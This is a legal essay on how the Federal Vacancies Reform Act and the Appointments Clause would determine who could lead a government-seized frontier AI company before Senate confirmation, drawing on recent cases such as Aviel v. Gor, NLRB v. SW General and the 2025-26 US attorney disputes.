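# Acting officials at a seized AI company: the Federal Vacancies Reform Act and leadership before Senate confirmation

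## Why a seized AI company would start under an unconfirmed head

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 (the Vacancies Act) is the general United States law on who may temporarily do the work of a federal office that normally requires Senate confirmation. Presidents use it when a cabinet secretary resigns, or when a new administration's nominees are still waiting for hearings. If the government took control of a frontier AI developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that builds the most capable AI models, someone would have to run it from the first day. Senate confirmation can be slow, so the first head would almost certainly be someone the Senate had never confirmed for the job. Unless the law ordering the takeover supplied its own rules, the Vacancies Act would largely determine who could serve as acting head, and for how long.

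The government has seized no AI developer as of December 2026, but public ownership is no longer a fringe idea. In June, President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, read this as an endorsement of the logic of Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that voting shares would give the public a direct say over the technology, and he introduced a bill to that effect on 18 June. OpenAI then discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He calls for seizing the companies without paying their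 owners, and proposes doing so through the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defense.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a free-market think tank, treats full ownership and small equity stakes as versions of the same mistake, because both would have officials deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support. It prefers broad taxes or general regulation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes the equity plans as a President demanding a cut. Roll Call (2026), which covers Congress, judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans hold both chambers. White House policy also points away from seizure. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber,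 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies and praised their "self-policing". A takeover is therefore hypothetical and probably not imminent, but the law that would govern its first day already exists and is worth understanding in advance.

### The Appointments Clause and its two kinds of officer

The head of a seized AI company would need Senate confirmation because of the Appointments Clause in Article II of the Constitution. Under the Clause, the President nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's advice and consent. The one exception is that Congress may pass a law letting the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior Officers".

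The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) defines an officer, based on Supreme Court cases, as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. Making rules, enforcing statutes and judging disputes can all be significant authority. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2007 that signing contracts for the government also qualifies, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on that question.

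The head of a seized developer would presumably pass this test, because that person would commit the government to contracts for chips and electricity and might decide which agencies and companies could use the models. Calling the job temporary would probably not change this. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that a temporary post can still be an office if it is not personal to one individual, is not fleeting, and carries more than incidental duties.

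Congress might instead try to avoid creating an office, for instance by hiring a private manager under contract. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected this approach in its 2007 opinion, saying that Congress could not contract out the supervision of the Justice Department and then claim that no office of Attorney General existed. But the Supreme Court has never squarely decided the point. As of May 2026, litigants in a case about Elon Musk's work with the Department of Government Efficiency were still disputing whether the Appointments Clause applies to someone who exercises an officer's powers without holding an office created by statute.

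Officers are either principal or inferior. Principal officers include at least the heads of departments, who report directly to the President, and can be appointed only with the Senate's consent. Inferior officers work under the direction and supervision of a principal officer. The distinction depends on supervision rather than the importance of the work. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that certain patent judges had too much power for inferior officers because no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. It fixed the problem by giving the director of the patent office discretion to review them. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Court considered a panel of health experts whose recommendations determine what private insurers must cover. It found that the panel's members were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could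 remove them at will and block their recommendations.

A person in day-to-day control of some of the most capable AI models in the world could therefore be an inferior officer, provided that a confirmed secretary could fire and overrule them. The same person would be a principal officer if they headed a freestanding agency and answered only to the President.

Many federal posts need a Senate vote because Senate confirmation is the default for inferior officers as well as principal officers. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that advises on presidential transitions, gives the usual figure of more than 1,200 such posts in *Presidential appointments are hard to track* (2024), but cautions that a precise count is difficult. Its *FAQs* (2025) put the number at more than 1,300, out of roughly 4,000 political appointments. Congress has to pass a law to waive confirmation for an inferior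 office, and it has reasons not to, because confirmation hearings let senators question nominees, press their own policy concerns and extract promises. If a takeover law created an office without specifying how to fill it, the appointment would therefore require a Senate vote.

### Acting officials, and how Congress limited them

An acting official temporarily holds the powers of a vacant Senate-confirmed office without a Senate vote for that office. According to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview of the Vacancies Act, courts have usually said that an acting officer has the same authority as the officer they replace. An acting head of an AI company could dismiss the research director or order the release of a model, just as a confirmed head could. A President who is happy with an acting official therefore has less reason to send the Senate a nominee, and Congress has worried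 about this for more than two centuries.

Congress has usually set a time limit on temporary service. A 1795 law allowed six months. The first Vacancies Act, in 1868, cut this to ten days, and Congress raised it to 30 days in 1891 and to 120 in 1988. For most of that time, only the office's first assistant, meaning its top deputy, or someone the Senate had already confirmed to another post could serve. Attorneys General long held that a President could not start a new period with someone else after the deputy's ran out, and that the office then remained vacant and nobody could lawfully exercise its powers.

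The strict reading broke down in 1973, according to *The New Vacancies Act* (Rosenberg 1998), written for the Congressional Research Service. That year, the Justice Department began to argue that the Vacancies Act was only one of several ways to cover a vacancy. The department's own statutes gave all of its functions to the Attorney General and allowed the Attorney General to delegate them to subordinates. The department argued that the Attorney General could therefore assign the duties of a vacant post to anyone in the department for as long as needed. Every other executive department had similar statutes, so the same argument could have let them all bypass the Act.

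The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, rejected the argument. Rosenberg also rejected it, on historical grounds. The Justice Department's delegation power dates from the 1870 law that created the department, which Congress wrote to bring the government's scattered lawyers under one chief. The same law named the Solicitor General as the Attorney General's stand-in, which suggests that its drafters knew about the Vacancies Act and meant to work within it. I find no sign in this history that Congress thought it was exempting the department.

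Congress tried to settle the dispute in 1988. It extended the limit to 120 days and suspended it while a nomination was pending. A Senate committee also wrote in its report that the Act was the only way to fill these vacancies temporarily. The Office of Legal Counsel answered in 1989 that a committee report could not change the meaning of an older statute, and the Justice Department carried on as before. By February 1998, acting officials filled 64 of the 320 Senate-confirmed posts in the 14 executive departments, and 43 of them had served past the 120-day limit, including one at the Commerce Department who had served for three years.

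Congress moved to change the law after the Attorney General designated Bill Lann Lee as acting chief of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division on 15 December 1997, apparently in breach of the Act. At a Senate hearing the following March, Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a Republican, both objected to the department's practice and announced bills. Byrd's would have stopped the pay of anyone who kept doing a vacant job past the time limit. A broader bill failed to overcome a filibuster in September 1998, but its sponsors negotiated a compromise with the administration and put it into that year's omnibus spending law, which took effect on 21 October.

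That compromise is the present Vacancies Act. It gave Presidents more time, with a basic limit of 210 days, and in return it rejected the Justice Department's theory. The Act is the exclusive means of authorizing acting service unless another statute expressly provides one, and a general power to delegate does not count as such a statute. Congress also provided that some actions by a person serving in violation of the Act have no legal force and that the agency cannot approve them afterwards. Agencies still use delegation, in a form that many courts accept. A takeover law would very likely give its new agency head the usual power to delegate, so the old argument would be available again.

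### Who would be in charge on the first morning

Congress could build a takeover in at least three ways, and each would leave a different person, or nobody, in charge at the start.

The simplest arrangement would give control of the company to an existing department head, such as the Secretary of Commerce. A confirmed official would then be legally in charge from the first day, and there would be no vacancy to fill. But a secretary with a department to run is not going to supervise training runs. A subordinate would manage the company from its headquarters, perhaps a departmental official or the old chief executive working under instructions, with whatever duties the Secretary chose to delegate. The Senate would never have voted on that person, and it would probably have confirmed the Secretary before anyone expected the post to include an AI company.

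A new agency with a single head starts in a worse position. Its top office is empty from the moment the law creates it. It has no outgoing head to stay on for a few weeks, and no deputy or staff unless the law transfers some from elsewhere. The law gives the head powers, but nobody holds them until the President finds a lawful way to put someone in the office.

The members of a board that governs a government corporation hold its powers jointly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998* (2025) lists members of such boards among the officials the Act does not cover, so the President could not use the Act to name acting directors. Unless the takeover law provided for interim directors, the board would have no members until the Senate confirmed some, and the company's old managers would presumably keep running it with no one above them.

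Drafters can easily leave a gap in leadership before Senate confirmation, as Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, shows. The bill would stop short of a full takeover. It would move half the stock of each large AI company into a Treasury fund through a stock tax, and seven Senate-confirmed commissioners would vote the shares and choose representatives for the companies' boards. The President would have to pick the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, within 30 days of receiving each list. The bill sets no deadline for the lists or the Senate's votes, yet the tax would take effect 90 days after enactment. It has no clause on who votes the shares before the first commissioner takes office. The executive director would also have to wait, because the commission's chairperson makes that appointment with the commission's approval. The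 Treasury could therefore hold half of a company such as OpenAI with nobody clearly entitled to vote the stock.

A single-headed agency is the hardest test of the Vacancies Act, because one person would hold all the power and the Act might allow that person to serve unconfirmed. Suppose the President signs a takeover law on 1 March 2027 that puts one frontier developer under a new federal agency, led by an Administrator whom the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm. The law has no provision for who runs the company until an Administrator is confirmed.

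On the day of the seizure, the company's models are still serving customers, and its employees want to know whose orders to follow. Somebody has to decide whether a training run continues and who may have access to the model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Even if the President sends a nomination to the Senate that day, a vote could take months. Possible temporary heads might include the company's chief executive, who knows the business, a trusted White House adviser, or a confirmed official from another department. The Vacancies Act does not treat them alike, since it allows only an office's first assistant, officials already confirmed to other posts, and certain senior staff of the same agency to serve. A more basic problem is that Congress wrote the Act for offices that someone has just left, while the office of Administrator is new and has never been filled.

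## Checking whether the Vacancies Act covers the office

The President can use the Vacancies Act to put an acting Administrator in charge of the seized company only if the office meets four conditions. It must belong to an "Executive agency" and require Senate confirmation. It cannot be one of the few offices that Congress excluded. The previous holder must have died, resigned or become otherwise unable to do the job. The Administrator's office in the example easily meets the first three, but nobody has ever held it.

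### Is the body an "Executive agency"?

Federal law defines an Executive agency as an executive department, a government corporation or an independent establishment. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Guidance on Application of Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998* (1999), a government corporation is one that the United States owns or controls. An independent establishment is, roughly, any other executive branch body that is not part of a department, apart from the postal agencies. The Vacancies Act adds the Executive Office of the President and excludes Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the term covers almost the entire executive branch.

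A new AI agency would normally count as an independent establishment. The company itself could count as a government corporation. It would be one if the Treasury bought all the shares, and it might be one if private investors kept their shares while federal officials gave the orders, because control is enough. A half stake like the one Sanders proposes is harder to classify because the definition has no threshold for control.

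Congress can also exclude a body from the definition. In 2025 a federal trial court held that the Vacancies Act did not apply to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which channeled federal money to public radio and television stations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026). Federal statutes made clear that the corporation was not an agency for the Act's purposes, so the court did not need to decide whether the Constitution would treat it as private or governmental. In September 2025 a federal appeals judge, Florence Pan, wrote that the Library of Congress probably falls outside the definition too.

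A takeover law could therefore exclude the company from the Vacancies Act by accident. Congress might declare that the seized developer was "not an agency of the United States", perhaps to keep its engineers off federal pay scales. The Vacancies Act would then not provide for an acting head, even though the Constitution might still treat the company as part of the government and its head as an officer who needs Senate confirmation.

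### Does the post need a Senate vote, and did Congress exclude it?

The Administrator's post requires Senate confirmation, so it meets the second test. The Act would not cover a company manager whom the Secretary of Commerce could appoint alone, or a chief executive chosen by a board. Their exclusion would rarely cause a gap in leadership, because the Secretary or the board could appoint someone.

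The Act also excludes GAO officers, members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Surface Transportation Board, and judges of the specialized courts that Congress creates under Article I of the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service says uniformed military officers may be excluded too, because another statute defines an "officer" partly as someone appointed in the civil service. That could matter if Congress put the company under a military command.

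The exclusion most relevant to the seizure of an AI company is in section 3349c. It covers Senate-confirmed members of any multi-member board, commission or similar body that governs an independent establishment or government corporation. The exclusion would clearly apply to the directors of a board-run AI company, but not to members of a board that only gives advice.

A chief executive who also sits on the board is a harder case. The president and first vice president of the Export-Import Bank, a government corporation that finances exports, sit on its board because of the distinct offices they hold. The Congressional Research Service, citing an October 2025 trial court ruling about the bank, suggests that the exclusion might not apply to such officers. Drafters who wanted both a board and an acting chief executive could copy this arrangement, although one trial court ruling is weak support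 for it.

### Does the Act reach an office that nobody has held?

Section 3345 of the U.S. Code, *Acting officer*, allows acting service when a Senate-confirmed officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the duties of the office. On 1 March 2027 no one has ever served as Administrator, so no Administrator has died or resigned. The company's former chief executive does not count as a previous Administrator because the chief executive's job was a private one.

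The Congressional Research Service's *Temporarily Filling Presidentially Appointed, Senate-Confirmed Positions* (2024) says the Act "likely does not apply" to new Senate-confirmed positions that have never been filled. This is the clearest official statement on the question, but it is one sentence long and gives no reasons. The Office of Legal Counsel's 1999 guidance lists examples of vacancies, including the end of a fixed term, imprisonment and sickness, but does not discuss new offices. GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* does not discuss them either, although GAO reports breaches of the Act's time limits to Congress. No court appears to have decided the question.

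The wording of the Act favors the Congressional Research Service's view. Death, resignation and being "unable to perform" the job all happen to a person who holds the office, so these terms fit poorly when no one has held it. Other rules in the Act also make most sense for an agency that already exists. Senior employees can serve as acting head only if they worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, and no one could meet that requirement on a new agency's first day.

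One can still reasonably argue that the Act covers the office. Section 3347, which generally makes the Act the only route to acting service, applies to "any office of an Executive agency" that requires Senate confirmation, and it does not require that anyone has held the office before. In ordinary English, an office can be vacant from the day it is created. It would also be odd if the Act's limits protected the Senate's role in choosing every head of an agency except the first.

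Past practice gives this argument some support. In *Actings*, a study of temporary leaders across the government, O'Connell (2020) describes the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Congress began to require Senate confirmation for the bureau's director in early 2006, but the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013, and the bureau almost always had an acting director in between. O'Connell attributes the length of the vacancy partly to the Act's time limit on acting service, which restarted when President Obama took office in 2009. That explanation assumes the Act governed a post that no Senate-confirmed person had ever held. But the bureau is a weak precedent for a newly created agency, because the job of running it already existed in 2006 and Congress had changed how the director was chosen.

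The Congressional Research Service's view seems better, because section 3345 is the part of the Act that gives someone the power to serve, and it applies only when an officer has stopped serving. But if section 3347 still applies to new offices, this view means the Act would forbid most other ways of naming an acting Administrator while offering none of its own, which is an awkward result.

A court could avoid that result by holding that the whole Act covers only offices that someone has left. Section 3348 of the U.S. Code, which keeps an office vacant when nobody is serving lawfully under the Act, gives this some support because it repeats the words about an officer who dies, resigns or is otherwise unable to serve. The Act would then neither authorize nor forbid an acting Administrator.

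If the Act applies, the vacancy presumably begins on 1 March 2027, and the 210-day limit would start running then. That afternoon, the President could direct a Senate-confirmed official from another agency to run the company. If the Act does not apply, it would set no time limit on the interim head's service, but it would also give the interim head no authority. Anyone harmed by the interim head's orders, such as a customer who lost access to the models, could then argue in court that the interim head had no right to issue those orders.

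Congress could remove the doubt by including a sentence on interim leadership in the takeover law, as it has sometimes done in statutes creating new agencies. Without that sentence, the doubt would last until the first confirmed Administrator took office, after which any vacancy would be an ordinary one.

### Does firing the head create a vacancy?

The same words cause a different dispute once a confirmed Administrator is in place. Suppose the President fires the Administrator for refusing to release a model. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because a fired officer has neither died nor resigned and was able to do the job. Congress could have added removal to the list but did not. In 2022 a federal appeals court pointed out a similar omission in the Federal Housing Finance Agency's succession law, which lists death, resignation, illness and absence but not removal.

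The case for including firings is stronger. Someone who no longer holds an office cannot perform its duties, and "otherwise unable" is a broad phrase. The Office of Legal Counsel also noted that Senators Fred Thompson and Robert Byrd addressed the phrase on the Senate floor in 1998, and that senators gave firing as an example of what it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service, O'Connell finds that the text, the legislative history and the policy arguments favor covering firings.

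Interpreting the Act to exclude firings might not protect the Senate much. This narrower interpretation responds to the worry that a President could fire a confirmed Administrator and install a more obedient acting one the same day. But section 3348, which contains the rule that keeps the office vacant, uses the same words. If a firing did not trigger the power to name an acting official, it might not trigger that rule either, and the President could then claim that the Act did not apply at all.

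### Can the President name an acting head without a statute?

If the Act does not authorize an appointment, a President might claim that the Constitution itself grants the power to name acting officials. President Trump made that claim in 2025 about the Inter-American Foundation and the US African Development Foundation, two small government corporations that give development grants. They had a combined budget of nearly $100 million, and their governing boards have nine and seven Senate-confirmed members, respectively.

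On 19 February 2025 Trump ordered both foundations to shrink to the minimum the law required. Within a week he had removed every member of both boards because, in his view, they had not complied. On 28 February he named Pete Marocco, who ran foreign assistance at the State Department, as an acting member and chair of each board. Marocco then made himself president of both foundations, cancelled most of their contracts and dismissed most of the staff or put them on leave.

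The Office of Legal Counsel's *Temporary Presidential Designation of Acting Board Members of the Inter-American Foundation* (2025) argues that the President may name a temporary agency leader when no statute says otherwise. The Constitution requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and the Office reasoned that he cannot do so if an agency has no leader who answers to him. In its view, the Vacancies Act's exclusion of boards helped the President, because it meant that the Act's time limits, rules on who may serve and exclusivity provision did not apply to them.

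The Office accepted some limits. The vacancy had to seriously impede the agency's work, and the President had to send the Senate a nomination within a reasonable time. By the date of the opinion, he had nominated one person to both boards. But the President had emptied the boards himself because they resisted his order, and the Office treated that resistance as a further argument for letting him choose the replacements. A President could use the same reasoning to dismiss the confirmed directors of a seized AI company and replace them with one loyal official.

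Sara Aviel, the Inter-American Foundation's president, sued after Trump and Marocco tried to dismiss her. In April 2025, a trial judge ordered the government to treat her as still in office, and the government asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order. The court refused by two votes to one in *Aviel v. Gor* (2025). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Cornelia Pillard, reasoned that the foundation's board reports only to the President, so its members are principal officers and need Senate confirmation. The Constitution's one express exception is for appointments during a Senate recess, and the Senate was not in recess. The Vacancies Act did not authorize acting board members, and Marocco would not have been eligible under it anyway. Given these specific rules, Katsas thought it unlikely that the President's general duty to execute the laws let him choose acting principal officers at will.

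Judge Neomi Rao dissented because she thought Trump could fire Aviel directly and the trial judge had no power to reinstate her. But she agreed with the other two judges that the President probably has no inherent power to appoint officers outside the Appointments Clause, so all three doubted the government's main argument.

Aviel won a final judgment on 14 August 2025. In its *Aviel v. Gor* order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declared that the Vacancies Act does not permit acting members of the foundation's board and that members can take office only as Article II provides. The government then dropped its appeal, and the appeals court dismissed it on 2 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aviel v. Gor* case record. The appeals court's order therefore remains preliminary, and the court never fully ruled on inherent power.

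The African Development Foundation case took longer. The foundation's ousted president, Ward Brehm, failed to win a ruling in June 2025 because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that he had not lawfully held the job (*Brehm v. Marocco*, 2025). A Zambian consulting firm that depended on the foundation's grants also sued, together with two foundation employees whom Marocco had laid off. On 1 July 2025 Judge Richard Leon barred Marocco from acting as chair, but in November he narrowed the order to protect only the firm's grant, because the Supreme Court had restricted broad injunctions. Marocco then took charge again and cut the remaining staff off from their offices and computer systems.

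Leon gave his final ruling on 13 March 2026, more than a year after Marocco's designation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco* (2026), he held that the appointment violated the Appointments Clause and had no basis in the Vacancies Act or the foundation's own statute. He barred Marocco from acting as a board member or president and treated his acts in those roles as void. But he rejected the separate claim that the government had unlawfully dismantled the foundation, because the firm had not identified a single decision to shut the foundation down that the court could review, and because the statutes describing the foundation's purposes were too general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco* record, which runs to July 2026, lists a government request to clarify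 the order and several status reports, but no appeal.

The trial judges in both cases thought that the Act invalidates what an unlawful acting board member does, because the clause that nullifies such acts mentions section 3349c, the board exclusion, among the sections that apply. The Office of Legal Counsel had already rejected that interpretation, since section 3349c provides that the rest of the Act "shall not apply" to these boards. The Office's reading of section 3349c is more natural, but it would not have made Marocco's appointment valid, because a President still needs some source of power to appoint, and an exclusion from the Vacancies Act does not supply one.

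The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that every court to reach the merits of the inherent-power claim had rejected it, but that appeals were continuing. The government had taken one of these cases, a dispute over who runs the Library of Congress, to the Supreme Court.

The seizure of an AI company could also raise an argument that the foundation cases left open. Katsas noted that a 1973 decision had suggested the President might be able to fill a vacant office temporarily to deal with an emergency. The government claimed no emergency at the Inter-American Foundation, so the court did not consider the idea. If the government seized a frontier developer, it could cite the millions of people using the company's models and the risk that someone might steal the model weights. Those facts would support a claim of emergency much better than a dispute over development grants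 would. But the 1973 court also held that any such power would not let an acting director stay for four and a half months without a nomination, so the argument might cover the first days or weeks at most.

### The three forms of takeover

The table applies the four conditions to the three ways Congress might structure a takeover, assuming the law has no interim clause and does not declare the company to be outside the government.

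| | Existing Secretary controls the company | New agency under an Administrator | Government corporation under a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senate-confirmed office? | Yes for the Secretary, but not for a manager the Secretary appoints | Yes | Yes, if the law requires Senate consent for directors |
| Excluded? | No | No | Yes |
| Previous holder? | Yes | No | No |
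| Does the Act supply an acting head? | Yes, if the Secretary leaves | Probably not for the first Administrator | No |

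## Choosing who may act

Even if a court agrees that the Vacancies Act covers the new office of Administrator, section 3345 limits whom the President could put in charge of the company on 1 March 2027. It lets three groups of people serve as acting officials, and most people who know how to run an AI developer belong to none of them.

By default, the first assistant takes over without an order from anyone. The Act does not define "first assistant." A few statutes name the first assistant to a particular office, such as the one that makes the Deputy Attorney General first assistant to the Attorney General. For most offices, an agency regulation or internal order identifies the post.

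The President can override this default by choosing someone who holds another Senate-confirmed office anywhere in the government. He can also choose a senior employee of the same agency, who must have worked there for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy. That employee's position must pay at least the minimum for GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. Under the Act, only the President can make these choices, not the agency head. President Trump made 31 such designations on the first day of his second term, according to *United States of America v. Devonte Devon Jackson, et al*, a petition the Department of Justice sent to the Supreme Court in September 2026.

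### Who is eligible a week after the seizure

No senior employee would qualify at an agency that did not exist the week before. Waiting would not help, because only service in the 365 days before the vacancy counts. Someone who joined on 1 March would still have no qualifying service in December. Senior employees could qualify only after a confirmed Administrator had served and left.

Congress could change this by putting the Administrator inside the Commerce Department instead of a new agency. The relevant agency would then be the whole department, and the President could pick any of its long-serving senior staff, including people who already test AI models for the government.

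If the company became a government corporation with a Senate-confirmed chief, its managers might argue that their earlier work there counts toward the 90 days the Act requires "in a position in such agency", because the organization is the same. The Act does not explicitly say that the organization must have been an agency throughout that time. But Congress added this group in 1998 so that experienced government staff could fill in, and a court would probably not extend it to people who had been federal employees for a day.

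A new agency also has no first assistant. If the takeover law lets the Administrator appoint a deputy, nobody can make that appointment until there is an Administrator. If the deputy needs Senate confirmation, both posts must wait for the Senate. But if the law lets the President alone appoint the deputy, he could give the job to the company's chief executive immediately after signing the law, then claim that the chief executive had automatically become acting Administrator. Three federal appeals courts have rejected that kind of move in cases about US attorneys, and the Justice Department has asked the Supreme Court to review two of those rulings.

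That leaves officials whom the Senate has confirmed to other posts, such as the director of the White House science office, an under secretary of commerce or an ambassador. A typical White House adviser does not qualify, because most White House jobs need no Senate vote. The acting head needs no experience with AI and can keep the other job. So in the first week, the person legally in charge would most likely be an official from elsewhere in the government working part-time, and the company's old managers would probably keep making most of the daily decisions.

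### The nominee bar and *NLRB v. SW General*

The President might want to nominate the acting Administrator for the permanent job, but the Act generally bars a nominee for an office from also serving as its acting official. In *NLRB v. SW General, Inc.* (2017), the Supreme Court decided how widely this bar applies.

The case concerned the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, who decides which employers and unions to prosecute for unfair labor practices. When the post became vacant in June 2010, President Obama chose Lafe Solomon, who had run one of the Board's offices for ten years, as acting general counsel. Solomon qualified as a senior employee and had never been first assistant. In January 2011 Obama also nominated him for the permanent job. The Senate did not confirm him, and Obama eventually withdrew the nomination and nominated someone else, whom the Senate confirmed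 in October 2013. Solomon remained acting general counsel until that November.

In January 2013 a regional official working under Solomon issued a complaint against SW General, an Arizona ambulance company that had stopped paying bonuses to long-serving staff. The company argued that the complaint was invalid because Solomon had been serving unlawfully since his nomination two years earlier. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2015, and the Supreme Court affirmed by six votes to two.

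The justices disagreed about the opening words of section 3345(b)(1), "notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)". The provision bars a person from serving as an acting officer "under this section" if the President has nominated that person for the office and the person was not its first assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. Subsection (a)(1) makes the first assistant the default acting officer. The Board argued that by mentioning only that subsection, Congress had limited the bar to people serving under it. Solomon was serving as a senior employee, so on this reading he could keep acting while the Senate considered his nomination.

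Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, read the bar more broadly. The word "person" has no limit, and "this section" means all of section 3345, which includes all three groups. Congress wrote "subsection" or "paragraph" elsewhere when it meant something smaller. A "notwithstanding" clause only settles which rule applies when two conflict, and Congress had a good reason to mention first assistants there, because the Act provides that a first assistant "shall" serve, which conflicts directly with a rule that a nominee may not. Members of the other groups serve only if the President picks them, so there was less need to settle a conflict.

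Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Ginsburg. She thought a reader who saw an exception to one numbered rule would naturally conclude that it did not affect the neighboring rules. She also thought the narrower bar made sense, because a President could install an outsider as deputy and then nominate that person, whereas members of the other groups had either been confirmed by the Senate or worked at the agency for some time.

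Past practice supported the dissent. The government counted 112 nominations since 1998 that would have been unlawful or doubtful under the majority's reading, and the Senate had not objected. The majority replied that the statute's text was clear and that the Senate's silence did not show agreement. Justice Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately that the Constitution probably did not allow Solomon's appointment.

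SW General avoided the Board's order because it had objected to Solomon in time. I think the majority had the better reading of the words, but its rule gives Presidents an awkward reason not to nominate a trusted acting official they want to keep in place. At the seized company, the President could nominate one candidate for Administrator and leave a different official in charge while the Senate deliberated, so senators would question someone other than the person deciding which models to release.

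The Act has three exceptions to the nominee bar:

- A first assistant who held that post for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy can act while nominated.
- So can a first assistant of any length of service if the deputy's post itself requires Senate confirmation and the Senate has confirmed that person to it.
- A confirmed officer whose term is ending can stay on while the Senate considers reappointment, but this applies only to offices in executive departments.

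Neither the 90-day exception nor the reappointment exception would help the first Administrator. The 90-day exception fails because nobody could have been the deputy before the agency existed. A Senate-confirmed deputy, however, might be able to serve as acting Administrator while nominated for the permanent job. Suppose the takeover law created a deputy post that required confirmation, and the Senate filled it first, perhaps because the nominee was less controversial. The President could then use that confirmation as the basis for designating the deputy as acting Administrator, and nominate the same person for the top job. This route looks sound even under the appeals courts' reading of the first-assistant rule, because it does not depend on automatic succession, but the Senate would have to confirm the deputy first.

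### Does the bar lift when the nomination ends?

Solomon's nomination was no longer pending when his case reached the courts. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that this made no difference. The question arose again in 2025, when the Trump administration tried to keep Alina Habba in charge of the US attorney's office in New Jersey.

A US attorney is the chief federal prosecutor for a district and requires Senate confirmation. A separate statute lets the Attorney General appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose one. Attorney General Pam Bondi appointed Habba as interim US attorney in March 2025, and Trump nominated her for the permanent job on 30 June. The Senate did not act. As the 120 days ran out, the judges chose Desiree Grace, the office's first assistant, but the Justice Department fired her. On 24 July Trump withdrew Habba's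 nomination, Habba resigned her interim post, and Bondi made her the office's first assistant. The government said that this made Habba the acting US attorney.

The Third Circuit held in *United States v. Julien Giraud, Jr* (2025) that the nominee bar still applies after a nomination is withdrawn, because submitting a nomination is a single act that withdrawal does not undo. The government had argued that the bar covers only people with a nomination pending, since the statute applies when the President "submits" a nomination, in the present tense, and Habba's had been withdrawn. It also objected that any other reading would impose a lifetime ban on acting service. The court replied that the bar lasts only as long as the vacancy for which the President nominated the person. It added that under the government's reading, someone the Senate had rejected could immediately return to running the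 office.

That last argument seems decisive to me, because the Senate's vote would barely matter if rejected nominees could return as acting officials. But only the Third Circuit has ruled on the question this directly, and the pending Supreme Court petitions do not raise it. A President who had nominated the acting Administrator by mistake could still try withdrawing the nomination, at least outside the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the Virgin Islands.

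### Can the President create a first assistant after the vacancy?

Habba also lost on a second ground, which matters more to a new agency. The Third Circuit held that only the person who is first assistant when the office falls vacant becomes the acting officer automatically. Habba became first assistant more than six months after New Jersey's last confirmed US attorney resigned.

The administration did much the same in Nevada. The confirmed US attorney, Jason Frierson, resigned on 17 January 2025, and his first assistant, Sue Fahami, took over. Bondi appointed Sigal Chattah as interim US attorney from 1 April. On 28 July, just before the 120 days expired, Chattah resigned, Bondi gave Fahami a different title, and Chattah became first assistant. *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight* (Sutherland, 2026) explains that this kept Nevada's judges from replacing her.

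Several criminal defendants challenged Chattah's authority. In September 2025, a trial judge barred her from supervising their cases but left the indictments in place. On 17 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit unanimously agreed that she was not the acting US attorney. Four days later, the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion, with Judge Michael Park dissenting, in a dispute over grand jury subpoenas to the New York attorney general's office. All three appeals courts also rejected the government's backup argument that the Attorney General could delegate all of a US attorney's duties to the same person.

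The government's case starts with the words "the first assistant to the office". The previous Vacancies Act referred to an absent officer and "his first assistant", which might have meant only the deputy who had worked for that officer. In 1998 Congress replaced this with wording about the office. Chattah was never Frierson's deputy, but the Department of Justice argues that she was the first assistant to the office of US attorney. The government also relies on the Act's provision that the first assistant "shall perform" the duties, since performance continues for as long as the vacancy does. Under Judge Park's version of the rule, if there is a vacancy and the Act's time limit has not expired, the first assistant, if there is one, is the acting officer.

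Congress also knew how to tie eligibility to the date of a vacancy. The rule for senior employees and the nominee bar both depend on service in the 365 days before the office fell vacant. A separate law on inspectors general, who oversee federal agencies from within, defines the first assistant as the person in that post on the day before the vacancy. The general rule on first assistants has no such limit. I think this is the government's best textual argument, because the inspector general law serves almost the same purpose and Congress could easily have included a similar limit in the general rule.

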